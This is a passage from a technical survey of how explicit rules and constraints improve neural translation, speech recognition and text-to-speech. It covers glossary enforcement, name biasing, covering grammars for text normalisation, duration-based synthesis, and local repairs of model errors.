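$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\!\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i},\,1\right),$$

where $s_i$ is how often term $i$ occurs in the source and $t_i$ is how often a prescribed translation of it occurs in the output. The four teams scored between 72.8% and 83.6%, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 54.7%. This formula only counts words, so a term in the wrong place earns as much as one in the right place.

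WMT (2026) used documents of about 2,000 words, with a single glossary for the whole collection. The target languages, Polish and Basque, were also harder because their word endings change a great deal. WMT still listed constrained decoding as an approach teams might take. The table shows some of the results that Liao and Melero report from the 22 submissions. The measure accepts a term in any grammatical form.

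| Translation | Average | English to Polish | Spanish to Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| COZY-flash | 95.4% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
| HW-TSC | 95.3% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| TaT | 94.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

On average, the best system scored less than a point below the human translation in using the prescribed terms. In Polish, several systems used them more often than the human translator did, perhaps because the translator sometimes chose a more natural wording. In Basque, however, every system scored at least 2.7 points below the human translation. The human translation also scored below 100%, so not every point a system misses is an error.

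The 2026 scores are much higher than the 2025 document scores, but the languages, subjects and scoring all differed, so it is hard to say how much of the rise is progress. Systems fall further short on other tests. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports on a contest in translating English scientific texts into Turkish. A fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting translations to fit a glossary, but the models still followed expert terminology much less well than human experts did.

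### Teaching a model to read the glossary

Liao and Melero's experiment helps explain why models ignore a glossary. Developers usually fine-tune a model on translations paired with a glossary, but in many of these examples the prescribed term is the one the model would have chosen anyway. The model can get those examples right without reading the glossary.

They therefore had an earlier version of their model translate the examples without a glossary, and kept only those where it missed a prescribed term. This removed 47.5% of the examples. They then trained models on equal amounts of data with different shares of these hard examples. On the 2025 WMT sentences, the model trained only on easy examples used 78.7% of the prescribed terms, and the one trained only on hard examples used 89.9%. Overall quality did not fall.

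The largest gain, 15.7 points, was in Russian, although the terminology examples contained no Russian. The model must have learned to follow glossaries in general, as Dinu and colleagues' network had. Choosing hard examples mattered less when the data already contained many of them. A random sample from the unfiltered data came within 1.3 points of the best result.

Other teams used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, gave two small models a reward with two equal parts. One part was the BLEU score, and the other was

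$$R_{\text{term}} = \frac{\text{prescribed terms that appear in the translation}}{\text{prescribed terms in the prompt}}.$$

In English–German translation, rewarding the models for using prescribed terms raised Qwen3's use of them from 55% to 71% and Gemma 3's from 56% to 70%. Qwen3's quality score on CometKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no human translation, fell from 0.776 to 0.706, while Gemma 3's hardly changed, from 0.792 to 0.787. Both models still missed about three terms in ten, because a reward makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

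### When quality scores favour breaking the glossary

A translation can get a lower rating from a program like CometKiwi even if it has not become worse. Liao and Melero's system for WMT translates a document in chunks of about 500 words, then has the same model edit the sentences that CometKiwi rates lowest. They found that CometKiwi consistently gave higher ratings to edits that did not follow the glossary.

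The trouble came from glossaries that map several source terms to one translation. The Polish glossary gives "klapa bagażnika" for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" that follows the glossary must use the same term twice. An editor would naturally change one of them, and CometKiwi rated the sentence 0.13 higher when the second became "pokrywa bagażnika", which is not in the glossary.

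The researchers solved this with a program that accepts an edit only if it raises the CometKiwi rating and does not lower the share of prescribed terms in the document. They suspect that any system that optimises a quality score will need a similar check. Their evidence comes from one system and one scoring program, but the reasoning applies widely, because a quality score computed without the glossary does not specifically reward its terms. In Liu and colleagues' results, though, Gemma 3 learned to use nearly as many terms as Qwen3 with almost no loss in its rating. Most of Qwen3's loss therefore probably reflected a real drop in quality.

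Post and Vilar had seen a similar conflict in a translation network. When they forced "is said to" into the sentence about Berlin, the output matched the human translation exactly, but the network's score for it fell from −0.217 to −0.551. Forcing in more words from human translations generally lowered the network's scores further but raised BLEU. A search or editing step that relies on the network's score will therefore tend to remove the prescribed words.

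Whether an editor may vary a term depends on what the glossary is for. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a glossary that prescribes one form for reasons of trademark, safety or usability, and one that only offers guidance. Any other wording is an error under the first kind, but variation is often good writing under the second. For example, an author may introduce "machine translation" and then write "MT", and a French translation should normally use a short form in the same places.

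Dahan and colleagues compared four translation systems with human translators on English–French scientific papers and found that the systems varied their terms less than the humans did. Putting a glossary in the prompt made the systems more accurate and consistent by the usual measures, but worse at preserving the original author's variation in terms.

### Deciding when an entry applies

Enforcing a glossary term produces an error when the entry does not apply to the sentence. Most systems find relevant entries by matching strings of letters. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Accurate Translation via Semantically Appropriate Application of Lexical Constraints*, give the example of a Korean word that can mean either Covid-19 or Corona, the Mexican beer. If a glossary says to translate it as "Covid-19", a system that follows it will use that translation even in a sentence about imported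 beer. The more reliably a system follows its glossary, the more often it makes this mistake. A dictionary entry in a phrase-based system would cause the same problem.

Baek and colleagues added a separate stage that decides whether an entry fits. It compares the sentence with two examples of the intended meaning, and passes the term to the translator only if the word seems to mean the same in all three. They tested the stage on 600 sentences with 150 ambiguous words, and the best version was right 92.3% of the time. Entries are misapplied much less often as a result, but the stage will sometimes withhold a term that should apply.

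String matching can also miss a glossary entry. Liao and Melero's system gives the model only the entries whose source terms occur in the current chunk. It searches for the exact words and their dictionary forms, but if both searches miss an unusual inflection, the model never receives the term, and neither the training nor the editing check can help.

### New names in speech recognition

Speech recognition has a similar history. Older recognisers searched for the word sequence $Y$ that best explains the audio $X$ by maximising

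$$P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

An acoustic model supplies the first term, the probability of the sounds given the words, and a language model supplies the second. To connect words with sounds, the recogniser uses a pronunciation lexicon, which lists the phonemes, or basic sounds, in each word. "Knife", for example, is listed as "n", "ay" and "f". Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, explain that end-to-end recognisers avoid lexicons because these can contain errors, take work to make and do not exist for every language.

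The recogniser's word list made it easy to add a new name. To add "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, an engineer wrote down its pronunciation and gave it a probability in the language model. The recogniser could then output the word but didn't have to, whereas a translation system must use a required term. This was the right behaviour because a name should appear in a transcript only if someone said it. The recogniser could not output any word missing from the list.

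Huber and Waibel (2025) write in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* that adding a word this way is no longer possible in an end-to-end system. A network such as Whisper builds words from smaller pieces, so it can in principle write any name, but it often misses names that were rare or absent in its training data.

Researchers have partly restored the old control with word-list biasing, which gives the network a list of likely names while it runs. In one design, a small added network turns each name into a list of numbers. At each step, the recogniser compares these numbers with its internal state and scores every name as if it were an extra entry in its vocabulary. If a name scores highest, the recogniser writes the whole name at once. In another design, the recogniser picks the name that seems most relevant at each step and draws information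 from it. Engineers train only the added parts and leave Whisper's own parameters unchanged.

A newer alternative is a speech language model, which takes audio and a written prompt that can contain the names. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, compared three such models with the two designs for Whisper. The table gives the error rate on rare words in 48 hours of English YouTube recordings.

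| System | No list | Only the right words | Right words and 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, names as vocabulary | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Whisper, most relevant name | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The best design for Whisper removed almost nine-tenths of the errors on the listed words, while the error rate on all other words stayed at about 5%. The gain was smaller on company earnings calls, where errors on rare words fell from 18.7% to 9.8%. Two of the speech language models did slightly better than Whisper with a perfect list, but they performed poorly when the list included irrelevant names. They also recognised a name more often when it was near the start of the prompt, so the researchers alphabetised the words to make the comparison fair.

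A long list is more realistic, since nobody knows in advance which names a speaker will use. The researchers reduced the harm by adding a stage in which Qwen3-Omni listened to each recording and judged whether each name occurred in it. This stage kept 94% to 99% of the right names. On the earnings calls, it cut VibeVoice-ASR's error rate with 250 extra names from 16.4% to 12.1%.

The word list can also make a recogniser insert names that nobody said. When the researchers gave the best Whisper design 250 names from the earnings calls but left out the ones in the recording, its error rate on rare words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%. Most of the extra errors with long lists came from these insertions.

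Word lists fail for a different reason when a name does not sound the way it is spelled. Whisper transcribed "Lottia" as "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another, although "Lottia" was on its list. An engineer could have fixed this in an old recogniser by correcting the pronunciation in the lexicon. The simplest substitute is to replace "Lodea" with "Lottia" in the finished transcript, but this does not correct "Latia".

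Huber and Waibel (2025) describe a method closer to a lexicon entry. When a user corrects "Lodea" to "Lottia", their system listens for "Lodea" but writes "Lottia". They tested it on 300 recordings with names that the word list had repeatedly failed to fix. In these recordings, 82.8% of the listed words were still wrong. With one correction per name, taken from other recordings, replacing text in the transcript lowered the error rate to 46.2%, and the new method lowered it to 30.6%. Using both methods with up to four corrections per name lowered it to 21.6%.

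The method can correct a name that the recogniser replaced with another word, but not one it left out. It is also risky when the wrong word is a common one. Whisper transcribed PIPOW, the name of a software framework, as "PayPal". A correction from "PayPal" to "PIPOW" would help throughout a talk about the framework, but in other recordings it could turn real mentions of PayPal into PIPOW. Huber and Waibel suggest keeping such corrections only for the session in which the user made them.

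## Limiting the worst errors with explicit rules

Rules can make a system use certain words, as a glossary does, and they can also limit how wrong an output may be. Average accuracy does not measure how serious the errors are. Suppose one navigation system reads one distance in a hundred ungrammatically, as "forty five kilometer", and another reads one in a thousand as a completely different number. The second system makes a tenth as many errors, but its errors can make drivers miss their exits.

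Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the output is right. A limit on the worst errors covers every input. If $A(x)$ is the set of acceptable outputs for an input $x$, the system must guarantee that its output $y(x)$ satisfies

$$y(x) \in A(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

No test can establish this, because nobody can try every input. The guarantee has to come from how the system works.

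Text normalisation is the step in a text-to-speech system that turns written text into speakable words. It turns "6ft" into "six feet", and it reads "123" differently in "123 pages" and "123 King Ave". Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, distinguish two kinds of error in this step. If a system reads "45 km" as "forty five kilometer", listeners notice the mistake but still understand the distance. If it reads "thirty five kilometers", the sentence sounds natural and listeners cannot recover the real number. They call the second kind an unrecoverable error.

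### Rare errors in an accurate network

Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, trained neural networks on 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia. They took the correct answers from the output of Kestrel, Google's existing normaliser, which consists mostly of hand-written rules. The best network received each written item with three words of context on either side and wrote out its spoken form word by word.

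It read 99.7% of about 92,000 test items correctly. But about 93% of the items were ordinary words and punctuation marks, which a normaliser only has to leave alone or treat as silence. Among the rest were errors like these:

| Written | Correct reading | Network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mA | two milliamperes | two million liters |
| 55th | fifty fifth | five fifth |
| 11/10/2008 | the tenth of november two thousand eight | the same, but with "october" |
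| 18:00:00Z | eighteen hours zero minutes and zero seconds z | eighteen hundred cubic minutes |

Sproat and Jaitly suspect that the network picks wrong units because it learns to treat words as similar if they occur in similar places, and units of measurement all occur after numbers. A Russian version of the network read "16 GB" as "sixteen hertz". Learning similarity this way usually helps, and in translation a near-synonym is often good enough, but reading out a different unit is an error.

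Sproat (2022), in *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, argues that rarity in a sense makes such errors worse, because nobody can be sure when the next one will come. He also doubts that more data would solve the problem, since even thousands of examples had not guaranteed that a network would read every number correctly. He challenges researchers to eliminate unrecoverable errors with neural methods alone.

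### Choosing only among allowed readings

Sproat and Jaitly's remedy was a covering grammar, a small set of rules that lists every reasonable reading of an item without deciding which one is right. For "200 kg", it works like this:

1. The grammar lists the allowed readings, "two hundred kilogram" and "two hundred kilograms".
2. The network proposes the next word, with a probability for each possibility, as it normally would.
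3. The search program compares each proposal with the list. "Two" and "hundred" are acceptable. After them, "kilograms" is acceptable too, but "milligrams" gets an infinite penalty.
4. The program gives a large bonus to a reading that reaches the end of an allowed sequence. Without the bonus, the network might stop after "two hundred", because the program also permits unfinished readings.
5. If the grammar does not recognise the item at all, the network chooses freely.

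Where the grammar applies, the aim is therefore to find

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in A(x)} p(y \mid x),$$

where $A(x)$ is now the grammar's list and $p$ is the network's probability. The network still decides which reading suits the sentence. Constrained decoding for glossaries also controls the search, but it requires particular words, while this method forbids all the words outside the list.

The grammar was only about 150 lines long, and half of those were mechanical rules for moving a currency sign behind its number. It also used a list of about 450 money and measure expressions and a number grammar that a program had learned from a few hundred examples. A complete hand-written normaliser is far more work because it must also choose the right reading in each context.

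The program must calculate the probabilities before it removes the forbidden words. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues give the example of "123", for which a network might rate "one two three" and "one twenty three" equally likely at 0.4. The network then gives a probability of 0.5 that the first reading ends there and 0.9 that the second does, so the second scores higher, at 0.36 to 0.20. If the program removes the forbidden words first, ending is the only option left for either reading, so both endings get a probability of 1 and the readings tie.

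### Where the grammar does not match

The table gives the share of English measure and money expressions that Sproat and Jaitly's network read correctly, with and without the grammar. They trained this version on a smaller sample of about 11 million items.

| Test text | Measures, network alone | Measures, with grammar | Money, network alone | Money, with grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 97.2% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 100% |
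| Sentences chosen for these expressions | 97.9% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Only expressions not seen in training | 96.1% | 97.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The first row rests on only 142 measures and 36 sums of money. The last row matters most because a network most needs help with new expressions. In that row, the grammar removed nearly half of the errors on measures but did not improve the score on money, mostly because it did not recognise the expressions that the network misread. In the second test, the measures it did not cover included "30'" for thirty feet and "600 billion kWh", since nobody had written a rule for a number that contains the word "billion".

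Even a matching rule did not always help. The grammar recognised "Rs.149", a sum in Indian rupees, but the system still read it as "six". Sproat and Jaitly think the search had probably not kept any candidate with the right answer.

The rules protect only the expressions they cover. This is a serious weakness if the system falls back on the unguarded network for the rest, because unusual expressions are likely to be missing from both the rules and the training data.

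In Russian, the grammar filter clearly improved 67 readings, such as "ten kilonewtons" where the network alone had produced "ten kiloliters". Anyone who looked only at accuracy would still have removed the filter, because accuracy on unseen measures fell from 87.7% to 85.6%. But of the 50 readings that counted as worse, 34 were correct readings of items that the reference data wrongly treated as silence. In most of the others, the writer had made a grammatical mistake that the network corrected and the filtered system read as written.

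Zhang, Sproat and colleagues later learned most of the grammar from training data and tested it on 70,000 new sentences. Many of these presented an expression such as "45 minutes" as a single item, a format the network had rarely seen. Among the items that the grammar changed, errors on English measures fell from 453 to 75. Only one of the 75, "four grams" for "4 kg", was unrecoverable, and the learned grammar had wrongly allowed it. The most common kind of remaining error was harmless, such as "forty five minute" where the network alone had produced "forty five millimeters".

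They also compared their network, with the grammar, against Kestrel on text that people had corrected. The network had an error rate of 0.28%, compared with about 0.67% for Kestrel. But the network sometimes replaced a word with an unrelated one, in one case reading "but" as "Sunday". Kestrel, which is rule-based, never makes this kind of error.

This kind of filter needs a stage at which the output is still words. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues point out that it is hard to see how to apply one to a sound wave, so an end-to-end system that goes straight from text to sound has no obvious place for it. The best an engineer could do is add training examples, which might not prevent the errors.

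### Letting the rules write and the network choose

Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg (2022), in *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization*, avoided the fallback by reversing the roles. Their grammar generates every reading it can for the whole sentence, and a pretrained language model selects the most natural one. For "The train leaves on 1/4", the grammar produces readings including "one quarter" and "January fourth", and the language model selects the date. Because the language model only selects from these readings, it cannot introduce a number that the grammar did not produce.

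On 231 sentences collected for their ambiguity, this combined system got 94.4% right, compared with 68.8% for rules alone and 55.4% for a neural system. The neural system did better on Wikipedia text like its training data, with 99.1% against the combined system's 97.8%. On text from audiobooks, the neural system got 90.4% and the combined system 99.0%.

The two systems also made different kinds of errors. The neural system read "10001" as "one hundred thousand one". When the combined system lacked a rule for "75F", it produced "seventy five F", which is clumsy but keeps the number correct. The combined system's language model could still pick a wrong reading from the list, such as "Henry three" for "Henry III".

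### Language models as normalisers

Zhang, Bartley and colleagues at NVIDIA answered Sproat's challenge in *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023). They gave GPT-4 a few dozen examples, had it normalise each of 7,551 sentences 20 times, and took the most common answer. They checked by hand only the sentences where GPT-4 and Kestrel differed, so their counts leave out any error that both systems made.

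| | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 108 | 174 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Unrecoverable errors | 9 | 1 |

The researchers concluded that unrecoverable errors are close to non-existent in such models. They judged most of the nine errors mild and only about three as bad as an extra digit. A milder one was "eighteen ninety three ninety fourths" for "1893 - 94", from which a listener might work out the years. A worse one changed the first digit of a catalogue number, reading "004913" as "four zero four nine one three". Kestrel's single case was "nine elevenths" for "9/11".

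This is a good argument about averages, but it does not really answer Sproat's objection. Nine errors in 7,551 sentences is about one in 840, so a system that reads all day would make several. The researchers suggest adding a few explicit constraints to remove the remaining errors.

Sproat has since partly changed his mind. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six languages with different ways of building number names, so that no model could have seen them in training. One puts the units before the tens, as in "four and twenty". They gave each model a few dozen examples and asked it to read 500 new numbers below a million, either by reasoning or by writing a program and running it.

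Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages, and its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' hand-written grammar. The grammar gave special treatment to every multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 12 or 163, while the model correctly gave it only to the number one.

Li and Sproat consider the number-name problem practically solved, at least within the limits of this test. The test did not cover units, currencies or dates, which caused many of the earlier unrecoverable errors. Even 500 correct readings in one language are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. The condition in which the model wrote a program is therefore promising, because an engineer can read the program and it applies the same rules to every number.

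In 2021, most production systems were still largely rule-based, mainly because of the low tolerance for unrecoverable errors, according to Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues in *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization*. Their paper studied the reverse task of turning spoken words into written figures, where an error might turn "one hundred and twenty three dollars" into "$23". According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), some recent speech systems have only a very simple normalisation stage or none, and misread dates are still easy to find in the output of leading systems.

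Manku, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *EmergentTTS-Eval* that a rule-based text normaliser sometimes made the speech worse, for example on the amount "$1,890.125375". Using a language model to rewrite the text first helped more, although some errors remained.

### Giving every sound a duration

Rules can also go inside a network. Most neural text-to-speech systems of the late 2010s produced speech in short slices of time, called frames, each based on the frames before it. Attention determined which part of the text each frame corresponded to. The system skipped words if the attention jumped forward and repeated them if it slipped back.

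*FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) replaced attention between text and speech with an explicit count of frames. A separate tool first converts the text into phonemes, and the network turns each phoneme into a list of numbers. A small added part, the duration predictor, estimates how many frames each phoneme should last. A fixed copying step, the length regulator, then repeats each phoneme's list that many times. For example, four phonemes with durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 give eight frames, in order. The rest of the network produces the sound for all the frames at once.

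The durations are an intermediate stage that an engineer can read and change. Multiplying them by 1.3 gives 2.6, 2.6, 3.9 and 1.3, which round to 3, 3, 4 and 1, and the voice slows down. Lengthening the space between two words adds a pause.

To train the predictor, the researchers took durations from an older network that used attention. The duration of phoneme $i$ is the number of frames that attend to it most:

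$$d_i = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left[\arg\max_t a_{s,t} = i\right],$$

where $S$ is the number of frames and $a_{s,t}$ is the attention that frame $s$ gives to phoneme $t$. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The older network had several sets of attention weights, and the researchers used the one in which each frame focused most sharply on a single phoneme.

They then tested three systems on 50 sentences that are unusually hard to read aloud, such as single letters, long runs of digits and spelled-out file names.

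| System | Sentences with repeated words | Sentences with skipped words | Sentences with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 | 4 | 11 | 24% |
| Transformer TTS | 7 | 15 | 34% |
| FastSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Listeners rated FastSpeech's voice quality at 3.84 and Transformer TTS's at 3.88, a difference well within the margin of error. FastSpeech also generated the frames about 270 times as fast. With only 50 sentences, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but there is reason to expect a much lower one, because the design gives every phoneme a place in the output, in the right order, as long as its duration rounds to at least one frame.

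The rule covers only skipping and repeating. A phoneme can still sound wrong, and if the normaliser has turned "2 mA" into "two million liters", FastSpeech will say "two million liters".

### Speech systems built on language models

Many newer systems work more like a language model, generating speech as a series of sound codes and predicting each one from the text and the codes before it. These systems brought back skipped and repeated words. *AlignDPO* (2026) attributes the skips, repetitions and run-on speech to the lack of an explicit alignment between text and speech, which FastSpeech's durations supplied. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a worse failure, where the speech becomes incoherent partway through and does not recover.

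Repetitive text is especially difficult. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sentences that repeat a phrase many times, each paired with a sentence of the same length that never repeats a word back to back. When the phrase occurred at least six times, the models read only 18.2% of the repetitive sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the paired sentences. A model that relies on the preceding speech to track its place in the text can easily lose count, because every repetition looks like the last. FastSpeech does not need to count, since it gives each repeated phoneme its own duration.

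The researchers also tested two models that generate all the speech at once, and one failed in the same way, so this approach is not enough by itself to prevent the failure. Some recent models of this type have also dropped explicit durations. *RobustSpeechFlow* (2026) cites F5-TTS, which is simpler without them, and adds that stronger networks still skip and repeat words.

Most newer remedies train the model to keep its place, which is a soft constraint. Others enforce the order while the model runs, but *AlignDPO* objects that such methods often complicate the design and make it less flexible.

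An easier option is to check the finished recording with a rule. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) flags a clip if it lasts more than one second per word, or more than 1.5 times as long as a human recording of the same text. Two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips, and found repeated, skipped or invented words in 54 of the flagged clips and 3 of the unflagged ones.

On those figures, the rule caught 54 of 57 faulty clips, or 95%. That share would be lower in ordinary use, where unflagged clips are much more common. If the rule flagged one clip in ten, and the fault rates among flagged and unflagged clips stayed the same, it would catch only about two-thirds of the faulty ones. The rule also checks only for speech that is too long, so a clip that skips a word will usually pass.

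## Repairing one fault without disturbing the rest

Rules can catch the errors that engineers foresee. Other errors appear only once people use the system, and someone then has to fix them without breaking what already worked. A local repair corrects one fault and its close variants and leaves other behaviour unchanged.

### Three tests of a repair

Engineers can test a repair on three sets of inputs: $F$, the inputs on which people found the fault; $V$, close variants of those inputs; and $U$, unrelated inputs. If $f$ is the system before the repair and $f'$ is the system after it, the three rates are

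$$\text{success}=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}[f'(x)\text{ is right}],$$

$$\text{generality}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x\in V}[f'(x)\text{ is right}],$$

$$\text{locality}=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}[f'(x)=f(x)].$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the same three criteria for language models but calls success "reliability".

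In an invented example, a translator turns "6 feet" into "6 Meter", and its developers train it a little more to correct this. It then correctly translates all 10 sentences that users had reported, a success rate of 100%. It also correctly translates 45 of 50 new sentences with lengths in feet, a generality of 90%. Of 1,000 sentences that mention no lengths, 980 have the same translation as before, a locality of 98%.

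Even with a locality of 98%, this repair probably does more harm than good. Suppose the fault affects one sentence in 5,000. In 100,000 sentences, the repair then corrects about 18 of the 20 faulty ones and changes about 2,000 others. If one in ten of those changes is for the worse, the repair adds about 200 errors. Repairs for rarer faults need a locality even closer to 100%.

Comparing outputs before and after a repair for exact matches is too strict for translation, because a reworded sentence may be just as good. Researchers therefore usually compare BLEU scores, which show only the average loss in quality.

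### Changing a phrase table

In a phrase-based system, an engineer who finds "Meter" listed in the phrase table as a translation of "feet" can delete that row. The decoder can use a row only where its source phrase occurs, so the engineer knows without testing that every sentence without "feet" will get exactly the same translation as before. The engineer can also search a corpus for "feet" to find the sentences that the change could affect.

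Editing the table could still leave the fault in place or cause new ones. The table stores overlapping phrases in separate rows, so deleting the row for "feet" may leave a bad translation of "six feet" or "feet apart". A row also applies regardless of the subject. German uses "Fuß" for the unit and "Füße" for the body part, so a new row that strongly favours "Fuß" would help with distances but spoil sentences about sore feet. The edit can also change the words around the phrase, because the language model scores words in context.

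Some faults can't be fixed by editing a table row. If the words come out in the wrong order, the cause may be the reordering model or the language model, and adjusting either one affects every sentence. Such adjustments are even harder when parts compensate for each other's mistakes, as in the captioning pipeline.

### Storing the correction outside the network

In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency*, He, Meister and Su (2020) point out that the fastest way to fix a mistranslation in an online translator is to hard-code the sentence and its correct translation. The program looks up each input in a list of corrections before it calls the network.

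Hard-coding a translation always fixes the target sentence and leaves every other sentence unchanged, but it almost never fixes variants of the target. A stored translation of "Stay 6 feet apart" does nothing for "Please stay 6 feet apart". Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) object in *Editable Neural Networks* that lookup tables fail on small changes such as a paraphrase. Hard-coding is still useful for a dangerous or embarrassing error that has to disappear within minutes. Supplying a glossary at run time affects many more sentences, but it can correct only the choice of terms.

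### Fine-tuning on one type of error

Fixing a translation error in a way that also works for new sentences usually means changing the network. He et al. explain that this is hard because, even if someone can identify the computation that causes a mistranslation, it is often unclear how to change it without introducing new errors.

Researchers fine-tuned a translation system on errors that their own testing program had found. The program looks for phrases whose translation changes with the context. Bing's translator, for example, translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly when the phrase stood alone, but turned "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" into a statement that Holmes's blood becomes bad. The researchers trained an English–Chinese system, found 42 faulty translations of text from 80 news sentences, and corrected them by hand. After fine-tuning on the corrections, the system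 translated 40 of the 42 properly, and its BLEU score on an ordinary test set stayed within its normal variation. But the researchers tested the repair on the same 42 examples they had used for fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether the system would also avoid similar errors in new sentences.

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) came closer to testing all three properties. Its detectors are small programs that each look for one type of translation error. The detector for physical units has a table of acceptable German translations for each English unit and flags a sentence if the output contains none of them.

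The researchers refined the detector until people checking its output found no false alarms. Only 72 of the first 100 flagged translations they checked were real errors, because the detector also flagged good translations of idioms such as "missed by a mile". Requiring a number before the unit raised the figure to 94, and correcting the table, which had lacked the German "Morgen" for "acres", raised it to 100. However, the refined detector misses unit errors that take other forms.

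They then used the detector to produce training examples:

1. Take a sentence pair that the detector accepts, such as an English sentence about a fossil tooth "43 mm long" and its German translation.
2. Replace the unit on both sides with another of the same type, giving "43 feet" and "43 Fuß".
3. Repeat this with many sentences and units, and mix the results with an equal amount of ordinary training data.
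4. Fine-tune the translator on the mixture.

The table shows the number of unit errors that the detector found when each version translated 100,000 new sentences.

| Artificial examples | Unit errors | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 31.4 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 31.6 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 31.4 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 31.5 |

The sentences were new, so this is evidence that the repair generalizes as well as that it worked. The differences between 2, 3 and 4 errors could easily be chance. In the few errors left with 20,000 examples, the translator had dropped the unit along with a whole clause. The artificial examples train the translator to translate units correctly, so they can't correct a sentence in which it skips the unit.

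There is much weaker evidence that the repair did no damage elsewhere. The fine-tuning removed up to 17 errors per 100,000 sentences, so 18 equally serious new errors per 100,000 would outweigh the gain. A BLEU score from a test set of a few thousand sentences could not reveal damage that rare. BLEU scores also failed to reflect a much larger difference between two systems that Raunak and colleagues compared. The system that scored higher, 32.4 to 31.4, left out content in 742 of a million sentences, compared with 309 for the other.

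Learned scoring programs can also rate a faulty translation above the corrected one, as CometKiwi did with glossary terms. A reference-free version of COMET gave 8.73 to a translation that told children to stay six metres apart and 6.00 to the corrected version, which said six feet.

### Preparing a network for later edits

Sinitsin and colleagues tried to make networks easier to correct before anyone finds a fault. Their editor is ordinary gradient descent on a single example, which adjusts the parameters in small steps until the network prefers the desired output. During training, they repeatedly simulate such an edit and minimise

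$$L = L_{\text{base}} + c_{\text{edit}}L_{\text{edit}} + c_{\text{loc}}L_{\text{loc}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary training error. $L_{\text{edit}}$ is positive if the edit has not worked within a fixed number of steps, and $L_{\text{loc}}$ measures how much the edit changed the network's predictions on other inputs. The two constants set how much $L_{\text{edit}}$ and $L_{\text{loc}}$ count. The network therefore learns parameters that can be corrected quickly and with little damage.

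In a test on German–English translation, editing a normally trained network to correct its translation of one sentence lowered its BLEU score over the whole test set by an average of 0.76, a large drop for a single correction. In the networks prepared for editing, the drop was 0.35 or 0.17, depending on the step size. All the edits succeeded, and before any edit, the prepared networks translated as well as the normal one.

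The translation test was easier than a real correction because the desired translations were sampled from a similar translator, so they were already plausible outputs for the network. To test whether a correction generalizes, the researchers used images. After they corrected the label of one image, the network gave the corrected label to the most similar image in a test set about 86% of the time. The training also has to happen in advance. On small images, it took about 2.5 times as long as normal training, though fine-tuning an existing image network took under 48 hours on one graphics card.

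### Rewriting one association in a layer

Rank-one editing needs no special training and changes a single layer with one calculation. It treats the layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of numbers that enters the layer for a word, the layer multiplies it by its matrix of weights $W$, and the value $v = Wk$ comes out. To correct a fault, the editor picks the key $k^*$ that leads to the wrong output and a better value $v^*$, then replaces $W$ with

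$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v^*-Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently gives. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ cancels the denominator, so the edited layer gives exactly the wanted value. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and multiplying by its inverse pushes the change towards directions that are rare among those keys. The name refers to the added matrix, which has rank one because every row is a multiple of a single row.

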